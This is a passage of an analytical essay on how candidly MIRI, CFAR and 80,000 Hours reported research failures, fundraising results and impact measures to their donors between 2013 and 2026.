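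Soares offered MIRI's earlier work and the confidence of people close to it instead of results. The earlier work included logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, the president of CFAR and a MIRI board member, wrote that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" if she lacked the concept of deconfusion, but that with it they looked like a direct attempt at the critical problem. Soares reported that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some colleagues hoped it would open a way to attack all the basic problems of alignment, but outsiders could not test these opinions.

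MIRI also regularly forecast its own research progress. In its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how much progress MIRI would make that year in each of several areas. Such forecasts can be treated as promises, but outsiders can check them only where the research is public.

The 2018 appeal opened four days after Soares's announcement, with targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million. MIRI (2018) was open about the previous year's numbers. It had added two of the ten researchers and would spend about $3.5 million, a quarter more than it had forecast. The appeal also mentioned two forthcoming papers. One, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, came out in 2019 and became one of MIRI's best-known publications. The other, by Soares, was about how an AI could trust a successor it builds. Soares had written that it would be out soon, "Or,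 at least, eventually," but it appears in neither the 2019 nor the 2020 list of MIRI's highlights. MIRI (2018) recorded on its fundraising page that the drive raised $946,981 from 345 donors.

### The last appeal before the admission

By December 2019 MIRI had nearly kept its promise about hiring. It had gained eight research staff, one of them on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February. MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million, planned to add around ten more researchers by the end of 2021, and expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020. It acknowledged that its 2019 spending, about $6 million, was above the range it had given donors a year earlier.

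Its account of the research was much harder to check. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He said he and his colleagues would study a problem for hours, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and end up less confused than the week before. His one example was discovering that order theory, a branch of mathematics about ranking and arrangement, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results and expected some "reasonably soon".

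Even an honest appeal can make it hard for donors to judge whether research is succeeding. MIRI stated targets for money and staff and reported each year how far it had missed them, but these targets measure what goes into research. To judge the results, donors had Soares's sense of being less confused, and a researcher on a hopeless project might feel the same way.

The 2019 drive raised only $601,120. In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), Colm Ó Riain, who worked on fundraising, listed eight possible reasons without claiming to know how much each mattered. Several donors had told him that they disagreed with MIRI's secrecy or could not compare it with other charities because it published so little. Ether, Ethereum's currency, was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors were waiting for the price to rise. A change in American tax law had changed when some supporters gave,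 and nobody had given more than $100,000. He also suspected that MIRI had brought some donations forward by telling supporters, as Soares had in 2015, that money was worth more now than later.

The review is more careful about causes than most such documents. It presents secrecy as a prominent cause of the shortfall, but not the only one. The fundraising figures support that caution, since the 2018 drive took place after MIRI announced the policy and still raised more than the summer 2015 drive or the 2016 drive.

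### "Largely failed"

On 21 December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the research at the center of its last three appeals had not worked. Malo Bourgon, then the chief operating officer, wrote most of *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). He began mildly, reporting "limited progress" and possible changes of strategy, but later quoted Soares, who wrote that the project "has, at this point, largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as the focus of their work.

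Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. He listed MIRI's own failings first, the opposite of what studies of corporate reports usually find. MIRI stopped partly because he thought artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly anything a person can) might arrive before work at this pace produced anything useful. He thought it was better to give up and look for something with a real chance of success.

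MIRI admitted failure only for the research directions it had started in 2017, and Soares and others still had some hope for the underlying theory. A few of the staff would try to rescue the project, while others would move to new experiments or leave MIRI. The older mathematical research continued, and the update described new public work on it at length.

MIRI reported the news more bluntly in some places than in others. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), sent nine days later, MIRI said it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling the work back. On LessWrong, MIRI (2020) opened its summary with Soares's verdict and quoted the words "largely failed". The newsletter was accurate, but someone who read only the newsletter might have mistaken the failure for a delay.

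Donors who had given a year earlier had some warning, because the 2019 appeal had called progress slow. MIRI quoted that assessment fairly in the 2020 update, but did not remind donors that Soares had expected exciting results reasonably soon, or that MIRI had planned to hire ten more people to speed up the work. The 2020 update contrasts most sharply with MIRI's outlook in 2018, when nobody there expected the research to end soon, twenty-five months before its leaders gave up on it.

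This admission is still the best evidence that groups in this field value candor. Because the work was secret, no outsider could have exposed its failure, and MIRI could have gone on reporting steady progress for years. MIRI was also admitting the failure of Soares's and Yudkowsky's own project, the main thing donors had been paying for, which was much more serious than a management error by someone who had left.

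But MIRI did not need their money that winter. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It held no formal fundraiser and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. The update therefore shows that MIRI would admit a serious failure when it was financially secure, but not whether it would have done so if it had needed to raise $1 million by New Year's Eve.

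Five months later, MIRI received the largest gift in its history. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave digital tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million in each of the next four years and the rest from 2025. The day before the announcement, Buterin had given ether worth $4,378,159. MIRI did not say why either donor gave. Both had supported it in 2017, and cryptocurrency prices were again very high, so the gifts are poor evidence that donors reward honesty. They do show that the admission had not driven away two of MIRI's largest supporters.

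### From research to public warning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see a way out "through hard work alone". *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) set out the new plan, three months after MIRI announced that Bourgon would be its chief executive. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT, however, had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

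MIRI would therefore try to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. In a communications strategy later that year, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

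Six years earlier, Soares had told donors almost the reverse. In 2018 he wrote that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make research progress, that enough other people were doing outreach, and that MIRI's comparative advantage lay in research. In a footnote to the new strategy, MIRI published the dissent of one of Bourgon's colleagues, who argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and that regulators and AI companies needed technical arguments more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

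Several readers praised Bourgon for the change, and one admired the "epistemic humility" it must have taken. Another thought MIRI would probably achieve little in politics while discouraging people from technical research. A third called the new plan an improvement on a "deceptively dignified" resignation to death. The phrase referred to a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky had seemed to announce that MIRI's strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The third commenter later apologized for being nasty but left the remark up, saying that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public statements as trusted them. Someone else replied that the post had been needlessly confusing, but that people who disagreed with MIRI usually still found it candid.

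Critics elsewhere doubted whether MIRI deserved to be listened to about the future of AI. One, commenting on the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong, recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program in a basement, had mocked the neural networks that later produced ChatGPT and had played down the importance of computing power. The criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky could be wrong about how people would build advanced AI and still be right about the danger. A reader of the June newsletter from MIRI (2024) suggested that an organization that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence might need another new name.

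In December 2024 MIRI canceled a planned fundraiser, which would have been its first formal one since 2019. It had spent less than expected, its investments had done well, and its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years. It still asked for donations, partly to find out whether anyone would donate to support the new strategy. A reader found it odd that MIRI's end-of-year review included almost nothing about what it had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of the communications team conceded that the review was "light on details". The staff member said MIRI had spent the year on hiring, a larger office and long projects it would announce later, and that it was reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal.

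The post also described the failure differently. In 2020 Soares had said that a particular MIRI project had failed, possibly because of MIRI's own mistakes. Now MIRI said that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. Its leaders sincerely held this view, and in 2020 they had already been pessimistic about other groups' research. Still, the broader claim makes MIRI's failure look like part of a failure of the whole field. The words "largely failed", which Bourgon had quoted in his strategy update that January, do not appear in the December post or in the appeal a year later.

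### The 2025 appeal and its version of the past

In December 2025 MIRI asked for $6 million to bring its reserves to $16 million, or two years' spending. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and to spend about $8 million in 2026 (MIRI, 2025).

The size of the shortfall depended on the choice to aim for two years of reserves. MIRI had based its 2015 targets on one year's reserves, which would have left it with $2 million to spare in 2025. In 2017 it had moved to a year and a half because it was growing, and by that standard it would have been $2 million short in 2025. MIRI explained that large reserves allowed it to hire people and start long projects with confidence. That is a reasonable policy, but a donor who read that MIRI was $6 million below its goal could have thought it was in more trouble than it was.

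Most of the appeal concerned a book about superintelligent AI that Yudkowsky and Soares had published that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and their interviews had drawn millions of views. MIRI added that the book had cost far more than it earned, and that it was too early to be confident about its effects. The promising signs it mentioned were more productive conversations with policymakers and comments from unnamed members of Congress that the book had affected their thinking.

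The plans were looser than those of ten years before. MIRI wanted communications staff to follow AI news, measure which arguments worked and keep in touch with allies, but it did not know whether it would hire one or two people or many more. It also planned to turn its draft of an international agreement into detailed proposals that politicians could use. One of these plans led to AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI that MIRI launched in 2026.

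In a one-sentence history for new readers, MIRI wrote that its "main focus from 2000 to ~2022" had been technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. Bourgon's own account, published less than two years earlier, contradicts this. He wrote that MIRI began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. It turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities of people interested in reasoning well and in preventing human extinction. Alignment research became the focus again in 2013, and MIRI began scaling it back in late 2020.

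By that chronology, safety research was the main focus for about half of the period. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* fits his account of the middle years, listing a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. The one-sentence history omitted MIRI's two most embarrassing facts: it had set out to hasten the technology it now wants to ban, and its largest research project had failed. The December 2024 post had more carefully described technical challenges as the focus for "most of" MIRI's history, which is at least arguable.

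By late 2026 MIRI had changed its emphasis again, saying in a post its leaders endorsed that it had been warning about extinction from superintelligent AI "for over two decades". This is true counting from about 2003, but in 2018 MIRI told donors that persuasion was a job for others, and warning the public became its main work only in 2023.

### How well the drive did

A matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund covered $1.6 million of the $6 million target, leaving $4.4 million for donors. They gave $1,802,437, or 41 percent of that amount. The match brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57 percent of the target.

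MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the 57 percent and acknowledges that the drive fell short. It omits the 41 percent, which better measures how donors responded. It also calls the result "the strongest fundraising outcome in MIRI's history", a claim that can be checked against the earlier drives.

| Drive | Targets | Raised, including matches | Donors |
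|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 |
| 2016 | $750,000, $1 million, $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 |
| 2017 | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 |
| 2018 | $500,000, $1.2 million | $946,981 | 345 |
| 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | over 259 |
| 2025 | $6 million, $10 million | $3,402,437 | about 350 |

The claim is correct for totals that include matching funds, since the 2025 total is the largest and the 2017 total also includes a match. Without the matches, the 2025 drive raised $1.8 million, 18 percent less than the roughly $2.2 million raised in 2017, from about the same number of people. Donors in 2017 also gave twice MIRI's highest target. In MIRI's favor, over a third of that $2.2 million came from Buterin, and MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices were falling in late 2025. MIRI also gained 195 new donors in its first formal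 fundraiser for the new strategy.

The match probably affected when people gave, and perhaps how much. MIRI would receive the $1.6 million only to the extent that other donors matched it by the end of December. Donors gave $514,853 before Christmas and $1,287,584 from Christmas Day on, including $582,427 on 31 December. When MIRI first added up the gifts in January, they came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to claim the whole grant.

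In January a donor MIRI did not name offered $2.9 million to make up the shortfall, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterward. Together, the two gifts were more than seven times what about 350 people had given in December. As in 2016, publicly missing its target had helped MIRI, at least with the first donor.

MIRI said that all this money had roughly tripled its reserves. If it held the $10 million it had expected to have at the end of 2025, the new total would be about $26 million before any spending in 2026, or 2.6 times as much. That would cover more than three years at its planned rate of spending. As of early November 2026, MIRI's list of updates included no year-end appeal. One could still have followed, since its 2017, 2018 and 2025 appeals had opened in late November or December, but MIRI no longer needed one by its own two-year standard.

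## CFAR: what donors were paying for

In 2012 the Singularity Institute handed its rationality training to CFAR, which offered it to the public. Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the organization, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR's main product was a workshop of four days or slightly more, which at one time cost $3,900. Participants learned, for example, to spend five minutes by the clock trying to solve any important problem they noticed. Later workshops taught "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

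CFAR was supposed to be cause-neutral: it would teach people to reason without telling them which problems to work on. Galef and Smith had joined to build that kind of organization. Salamon was also motivated by AI risk, which she had worked on since 2008. She later recalled that the first camps, which still legally belonged to the Singularity Institute, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official program, but AI safety still influenced whom she wanted to admit and how hard she tried to keep control of the organization.

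Some early donors gave partly to encourage openness. CFAR (2013) posted an appeal on LessWrong that December, and one reader pledged $750 in the comments to "positively reinforce CFAR for finally posting this". The reader expected matches from an employer and from the drive to bring the total to $3,000.

### The study of participants

In December 2015, eleven days before its year-end appeal, CFAR published its main evidence that its workshops worked. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR researcher Dan Keys (2015), compared participants' survey answers from about a week before their workshop with their answers from about a year afterward. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69 percent) completed the second.

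Keys reported each change as an effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants had differed from one another before the workshop. An effect size of 0.3 would lift an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. These are some of his results:

| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
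| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or school | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | No |

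Thirteen of the 24 measures in his summary improved significantly, when chance alone would produce one or two at most. Participants gave better answers a year later, but it is much less clear that the workshop was the reason, because the study had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012, but Keys explained that a larger one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year.

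Keys was thorough in checking other explanations for the improvement. People who got nothing from the workshop might have ignored the second survey, so he followed up with non-respondents from two workshops until 88 percent had answered. The average improvement in that group was the same as in the whole sample. People might also have been improving anyway, but those surveyed after a longer gap had not improved more. He had less evidence against the possibility that people sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover. To check this, he polled CFAR's own staff, who thought that participants tended to arrive when their lives were going slightly better than usual.

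None of the five largest improvements was measured with an established psychological scale, and CFAR had written at least four of those questions itself. Keys singled out the top two as less trustworthy because the workshop taught participants that planning ahead and having helpful emotions were good, which might have influenced their answers. To get around this, CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant. Keys promised to report the results once the analysis was complete.

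The study contains almost no evidence on whether participants reasoned better, which was what CFAR claimed to teach. Keys tested four common reasoning errors, giving each question to half the participants before the workshop and half after, so that nobody saw it twice. This left too few answers to detect three of the errors, even before the workshop. He tested the fourth with a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, who looks at George, who is unmarried. A married person must be looking at an unmarried one, whether or not Anne is married. Before the workshop 34 percent got this right, and afterward 43 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

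### The review of 2015

In its year-end appeal, CFAR wrote that participants liked the workshops and seemed to benefit, but that its mission was to affect the world. Its central goal for 2015 had been a program that would "more directly justify CFAR's claim to be an effective altruist project". It believed it had found one in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course to find and train people for AI safety research. MIRI covered the costs and paid CFAR another $85,000. Soares called the program "a resounding success" that had led to several hires at MIRI.

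CFAR had set five concrete goals a year earlier. It met the first two by creating a measure of how useful participants were to the world and starting to track it, but then found the measure too unwieldy and awkward to use on people regularly. It had probably met the third. It had not checked the fourth and fifth, but said it should and would. CFAR explained that it had mostly dropped the goals to run the fellows program, which it thought served their purpose better. This is reframing, but CFAR did it openly, listing the old goals beside the new account.

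CFAR's forecasts were bolder. It hoped to add about 1,000 alumni in 2016, nearly ten times its usual number, and thought it could become "largely or maybe even entirely financially self-sustaining" that year. Ten years later, it counted about 1,900 attendances at its longer programs over its whole history, including repeat attendances, so it is very unlikely that 1,000 new people came in 2016. It did not become self-sustaining either, since it accepted a grant of more than $1 million that year.

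CFAR also told readers that "a large majority of our funding comes from small donors". Earlier in the same post, it had said that donations of all sizes supplied only a little over half of its revenue after workshop costs, with the rest coming from workshop fees and MIRI. The statement could still be true of donations alone, but a small donor who thought it described the whole budget would have overestimated how much CFAR depended on small donors.

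### What the largest funder wanted

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, including $120,000 for a European summer program for mathematically gifted teenagers. It was interested in the workshops mainly because they drew people into effective altruism, and it also valued CFAR's ability to find people for work on AI risk. As evidence it cited MIRI's new recruits and the apparently significant part CFAR's workshops had played in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other dangers to humanity.

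Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations fell below the funder's usual standards and had made only limited improvements in two years. It also reported that the 2015 winter fundraiser had gone "relatively poorly" and left CFAR with very small reserves. The frank review of 2015 had therefore not persuaded enough donors, though there is no way to know whether a less frank one would have raised more. Open Philanthropy hoped that money would help CFAR fix its weaknesses. It asked CFAR to publish figures on its impact, especially on alumni who had changed their career plans, a measure that 80,000 Hours also used.

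Open Philanthropy had finished evaluating MIRI by the time it published its reasons, and had substantially lowered its estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI, though it remained very unsure. Because the case for CFAR's usefulness depended partly on the case for MIRI's, donors who doubted MIRI had reason to doubt CFAR too.

### The new focus of December 2016

On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on the small number of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and on AI safety in particular. It compared the change to the Singularity Institute's reforms under Muehlhauser. CFAR argued that progress on AI safety depended less on how many people supported the cause than on how well they could think together. It called this "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", after the Brier score for forecast accuracy, though a commenter pointed out that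 better forecasters have lower Brier scores.

Several readers thought the focus would undermine the teaching. One, who had enjoyed a workshop that May, wrote that they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. Another, who thought AI safety was important, worried that students would feel pressure to accept the community's view of it instead of working it out for themselves. This reader suggested a second organization for the AI work, but Salamon doubted there was enough money or staff for two. She had added a note to the post saying that CFAR's aim was explicitly AI safety. After this exchange she deleted the note and quoted it in her reply.

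When asked whether the public workshops would end, Salamon said they would continue for now. CFAR valued having a varied community of people interested in rationality and still needed the workshop revenue.

Nine days after the announcement, CFAR posted Salamon's fuller answer. Many people had told her that they wanted CFAR to stay neutral because they cared about AI safety, and a neutral CFAR could attract people whom an AI organization would put off. She promised to give students all the information they would want, even where CFAR thought it misleading, and to introduce them to skilled thinkers on any side. She wrote that CFAR should not do anything to students that would work less well if they knew the reasoning behind it.

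In a footnote she admitted that she had "goofed this up historically", especially with Smith and Galef, who had joined to create a neutral organization. She blamed poor planning rather than deviousness. She later recalled that concern about AI had made her want to keep control of CFAR, which is harder to explain that way.

Some donors withdrew. A lawyer who had attended an early camp in 2011 and made modest annual gifts expected to stop giving. The lawyer argued that staff who worked and socialized only with people worried about AI would be tempted to teach only the methods of reasoning that led to that worry. The lawyer also argued that outsiders could hardly tell whether anyone was reducing AI risk, whereas they could see whether global temperatures were falling. The lawyer had hoped to see rationalist tycoons, mayors and DJs within five years, and was disappointed to find "a handful of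 reasonably happy rationalist families", a holiday party and a couple of research institutes.

Another donor, who had given less because they suspected CFAR was not neutral, now refused to give "even 1 cent" but offered to fund a neutral replacement more generously. Others were pleased. One was relieved that CFAR was being open about its goals, and another planned to keep donating. A defender argued that people can plan together more easily when each knows the others are committed to the same cause, and that CFAR would destroy that assurance by posing as neutral.

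Readers of the mission statement that CFAR published that month complained of jargon and asked for evidence. One wanted to know the outcomes of earlier workshops for AI researchers. Another asked for evidence that the people CFAR trained were unusually well placed to help the world. Salamon gave her shortest version of the mission, "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", in a comment on Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. She added that she had not worked out how to say it clearly.

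The announcement revealed CFAR's existing priorities as much as it changed them. CFAR had already trained researchers for MIRI, and its largest funder had publicly stated an interest in recruitment. The donors who left could have suspected this from a careful reading of the 2015 review.

### Reports before the quiet years

CFAR's appeals after 2016 relied more openly on AI safety. In December 2017 *The Story CFAR*, an outside endorsement addressed to donors, praised the staff for helping students have an impact "in AI Safety and other places that matter". CFAR also improved its financial reporting, one of Open Philanthropy's requests. Its appeal for the 2019 drive, *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*, offered a newsletter, a public question session and an overview of its finances from 2018 to 2020, with a link to an independent auditor's report.

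According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 CFAR had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $300,000 from EA Funds. All three funders supported work on AI risk. Small donors were very unlikely to be CFAR's main source of money by then, whatever their share had been in 2015.

CFAR (2025) described itself as active from 2012 to 2020 and then "pretty quiet until mid-2025". During the quiet years it still kept a venue in Bodega Bay, on the California coast, and in the autumn of 2022 it ran four workshops in the Czech Republic. The workshops were free because CFAR had planned them when money was easier to get.

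### Salamon's account of the past

In a long appeal that CFAR published in December 2025, its executive director, Salamon, wrote that a large majority of donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety groups, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. Many workshop customers were effective altruists who objected less to the price because they had heard that the training would make them better effective altruists.

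Salamon also said that the need to look right had affected what CFAR told people. She had tried to claim that CFAR was run in the best, most efficient or most rational way. Whenever someone publicly suggested a better way, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it, or prevent such people from objecting next time, for example "by withholding information about our workings". From 2014 to 2020, public doubts about CFAR made her "freak out", because she thought staff would lose heart if even a few critics said they were doing it wrong.

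This is a rare first-hand account of why an organization might hide things. Salamon cites staff morale, though readers might have expected her to cite donors. Her account seems to conflict with her 2016 promise to do nothing that would work less well if people understood it. But that promise was about students, and she does not say what CFAR withheld or when, so it is unclear whether she broke it.

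She thought the workshops had suffered. She had been frightened about AI all the time, and she was most interested in participants who might do AI safety work, give money or spread the culture. She was too tired to care much about what others could teach her. Many staff worked more than 60 hours a week. The new CFAR would not aim to recruit for AI safety, its instructors would all work part-time, and it would close rather than return to its old methods.

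Leah, a former instructor, confirmed part of this in the comments. She recalled that some colleagues saw CFAR as their best way of reducing existential risk, while she saw her own job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, had strongly opposed CFAR in the comments on an earlier post. Salamon told potential donors about his opposition and said that several old friends and colleagues also had doubts.

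### What the appeal leaves out

Salamon's account of donors' motives largely corrects the picture of CFAR as neutral, but she does not discuss the claims CFAR once made about results, including the study of 135 participants, the survey of their friends and the hope of 1,000 new alumni in one year. She says only that randomized trials have not verified most of CFAR's material. She also does not consider what CFAR owed the donors who had paid for a neutral organization before December 2016.

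Her criticism of the old CFAR also helps sell the new one. She marked the problem of doing things "to" participants as "looks solved", based on a tiny pilot and one workshop in November 2025. Her evidence was that she felt relaxed, participants seemed friendlier and the staff enjoyed reading the exit surveys. This is weaker evidence than Keys had in 2015. She also opened by crediting CFAR with helping to create the AI safety movement and sending people to MIRI, which were achievements of the approach she was giving up.

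The post was a poor sales pitch in other ways, which makes it more credible. Salamon said she was wary of effective altruists who wanted a proven way to turn money into good results, a group that had supported CFAR for years. She called her own motives concerning AI complicated and left them to a separate post.

Salamon also announced in the appeal that CFAR might bring Smith back onto its workshop staff. Seven years earlier, CFAR had said publicly that he would hold no staff or volunteer roles, though he remained welcome among the alumni. Salamon did not repeat the reasons for that decision. She had worked closely with him for two years at a CFAR spinoff and found the work "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". She thought a fundraising post was an honorable place to announce this, because anyone who objected could decline to give. Two readers could not find the original statement through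 her link, and a third explained that the statement referred only to an unnamed staff member.

Most of the discussion was about the future. One reader was glad that two thirds of the old classes would remain, while another wondered whether the CFAR name would keep the staff in old habits. A third asked who was in charge, and Salamon said she was. Salamon had reported that an instructor, Jack Carroll, had liked participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war". Carroll explained that he had exaggerated, and that he used to hide between classes because he felt he was there to represent CFAR and its skills.

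### The money and the results

CFAR had about $129,000, which it described as four months' runway. It set a basic target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000, the amount it thought it needed to reach the end of 2026 comfortably. For the year, it expected to lose about $131,000 on four workshops and $85,000 on the venue after rental income, and to spend $72,000 on administration and $25,000 on developing classes. These costs would use up its reserves and leave it about $184,000 short, so the higher target was close to what it needed.

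The runway figure left out the venue. Salamon did not want to sell the property, but she wrote that a sale would pay for a few years of operations, so CFAR would probably carry on even if nobody donated. Few organizations tell donors this so plainly. Donors who gave $200 could have a T-shirt reading "don't believe everything you think", and for $5,000 the staff would take the donor to lunch and write a post about the donor's best qualities.

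CFAR reported in 2026 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, that the drive had fallen short, but it did not give a total or say which target it had missed. In the same month as the drive, MIRI raised $1.8 million from donors by warning about AI. The two appeals differed in too many ways to be a fair test of Salamon's explanation of why people used to give to CFAR, but the results are consistent with it.

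CFAR still had some of its old sources of money. Earlier in 2025 it had received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor, together well over its higher target, and Salamon expected more from the fund. CFAR spent the donations from the drive on staff who were preparing workshops. It held one workshop in January 2026 and scheduled the next for September, though it had forecast four for the year.

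## 80,000 Hours: measuring impact and publishing mistakes

80,000 Hours grew out of a February 2011 talk by Benjamin Todd, an Oxford student, and the philosopher William MacAskill about which careers do the most good. About 25 people came, and Todd later counted perhaps six who completely changed their careers. Todd ran the organization until 2022. It publishes articles and a podcast, lists jobs and advises people individually. For years it treated career changes as its main result.

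Such results are hard to verify. An organization's counterfactual impact is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the career someone would otherwise have had, so 80,000 Hours mostly asked the people it had advised.

80,000 Hours' early claims about its impact were confident. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted 107 people who had changed their plans and calculated that they would spend at least 85 years of work on something different over the next four years. It concluded that the organization had influenced about five times as much labor as it had used. The latest evidence in *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) was a survey with 218 responses, in which 85 people said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans significantly.

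80,000 Hours (2016) told donors that asking whether it had justified its costs was like asking whether Google was profitable in 2000, but then argued that it had. One argument concerned earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. It put its costs at £1.5 million, including what its staff could have earned and given away in other jobs. Fifteen large donors credited it with about £676,000 of their past gifts, less than half its costs. Including the gifts they expected to make by 2019 raised the total to 4.5 times the costs, but about 90 percent of that total was forecast. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that some donors might be telling it what it wanted to hear.

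### A score for career changes

Some career changes do much more good than others, so 80,000 Hours began to weight them. It called the score "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC. In the version 80,000 Hours used in its review of 2018, staff gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. They considered how much more good the person would do in the new career, how likely the change was to have happened anyway, and whether the person would have made it a few years later. The discount for the last two could be 80 percent or more. With an 80 percent discount, a change that would be worth 500 points if 80,000 Hours were entirely responsible would be worth 100.

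One of the top examples was Cullen, a law student at Harvard who had planned to practice corporate law and donate, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Cullen estimated a less than 5 percent chance of being on that path without 80,000 Hours. The organization thought this estimate was probably too low, but considered the change very valuable even if the true chance was much higher.

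The review of 2018 listed these changes for the year:

| Rating | Changes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | 487 |
| 10 | 38 | 380 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| -1 (made things worse) | 4 | -4 |

These add up to 1,863 points. The official total was 1,713, apparently because 80,000 Hours deducted points for people it had downgraded and counted only the increase for people it had upgraded. Ten people accounted for more than half of the points. Over the organization's history, 21 people rated 100 or higher accounted for about half of roughly 6,000 points, so a mistake about those few would distort the total.

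80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) uses a new scale for rating changes. The highest rating had been 10, and the organization had come to believe that some changes deserved 100 or 1,000. It had set out to triple its points that year but dropped the target partway through. Points grew 31 percent on the old scale and doubled on the new one, where a single person accounted for roughly 40 percent of the total. 80,000 Hours also reported that its cost per point was flat, which was true only on the new scale. Its costs had slightly more than doubled, so a point on the old scale cost at least 50 percent more than before.

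A skeptical donor would look for this kind of change, since it followed an abandoned target and improved the result. But 80,000 Hours published both sets of figures and added the unrealistic target to its mistakes page. In June it had also set a replacement goal of 40 changes rated 10, and it recorded 50. In 2018 it missed a target of 2,200 points and said it would nearly have met it with updated weightings.

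80,000 Hours calculated for donors that 100 points had required $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time, although its totals of $3.2 million and about 6,000 points give $53,000 per 100 points. Donors and researchers it consulted typically valued a change rated 100 at $1 million to $3 million in donations. 80,000 Hours warned that this method might overstate its impact. Its own estimate was much lower: it thought a typical change rated 100 was worth at least a year of its staff's work, or more than double the cost.

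The review also set out a plan to grow the team to 25 in three years and reach 10,000 points a year within five. The core team reached 25 in December 2022, a year late. Nobody can check whether 80,000 Hours met the second goal, because it replaced the score in 2019.

### Ajeya Cotra's interviews

80,000 Hours drafted its review of 2018 that December, but did not publish it until its largest donors had responded. By then it had raised $4.3 million of the $4.7 million it wanted, much of it from a two-year grant of $4.8 million from Open Philanthropy. It delayed the next review too, explaining that it wanted everyone else to know its funding situation before it asked for their support (80,000 Hours, 2020). This was considerate to small donors, but the main funders had already made their decisions before outsiders could comment.

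Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, went back to some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organization than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organization's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

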